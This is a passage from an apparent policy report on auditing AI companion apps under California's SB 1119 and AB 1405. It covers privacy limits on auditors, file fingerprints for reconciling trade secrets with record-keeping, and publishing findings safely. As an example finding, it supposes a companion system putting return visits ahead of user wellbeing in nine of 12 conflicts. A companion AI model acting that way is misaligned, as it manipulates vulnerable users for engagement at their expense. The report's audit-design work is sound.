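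Users' privacy is a good reason to limit an auditor's access, even if companies sometimes argue for it poorly. People tell companions about affairs, illnesses and other people who never agreed to have their information shared, and deleting names from a conversation may not disguise who wrote it. Most of the requests in the first table don't involve conversations. For those that do, the auditor can write a query, watch the provider's staff run it on the provider's own computers, and take away only totals. If the auditor has to read some replies, the best source is users who agree to donate their chats, though they may differ from those who refuse.

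Trade secrets create a conflict between California's two laws. SB 1119 lets an operator forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, while AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. One solution is for the operator to store the files the auditor reviewed and for the auditor to keep a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing about its contents. If the attorney general later obtains the files, they can use the codes to check whether these are the files the auditor saw.

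The published findings needn't expose any secrets. For example, they might show that return visits took priority over wellbeing in nine of the 12 cases where the two conflicted. A competitor would learn very little from that about how to build a companion, but a parent would learn more from it than from a high-level summary of the company's policies.
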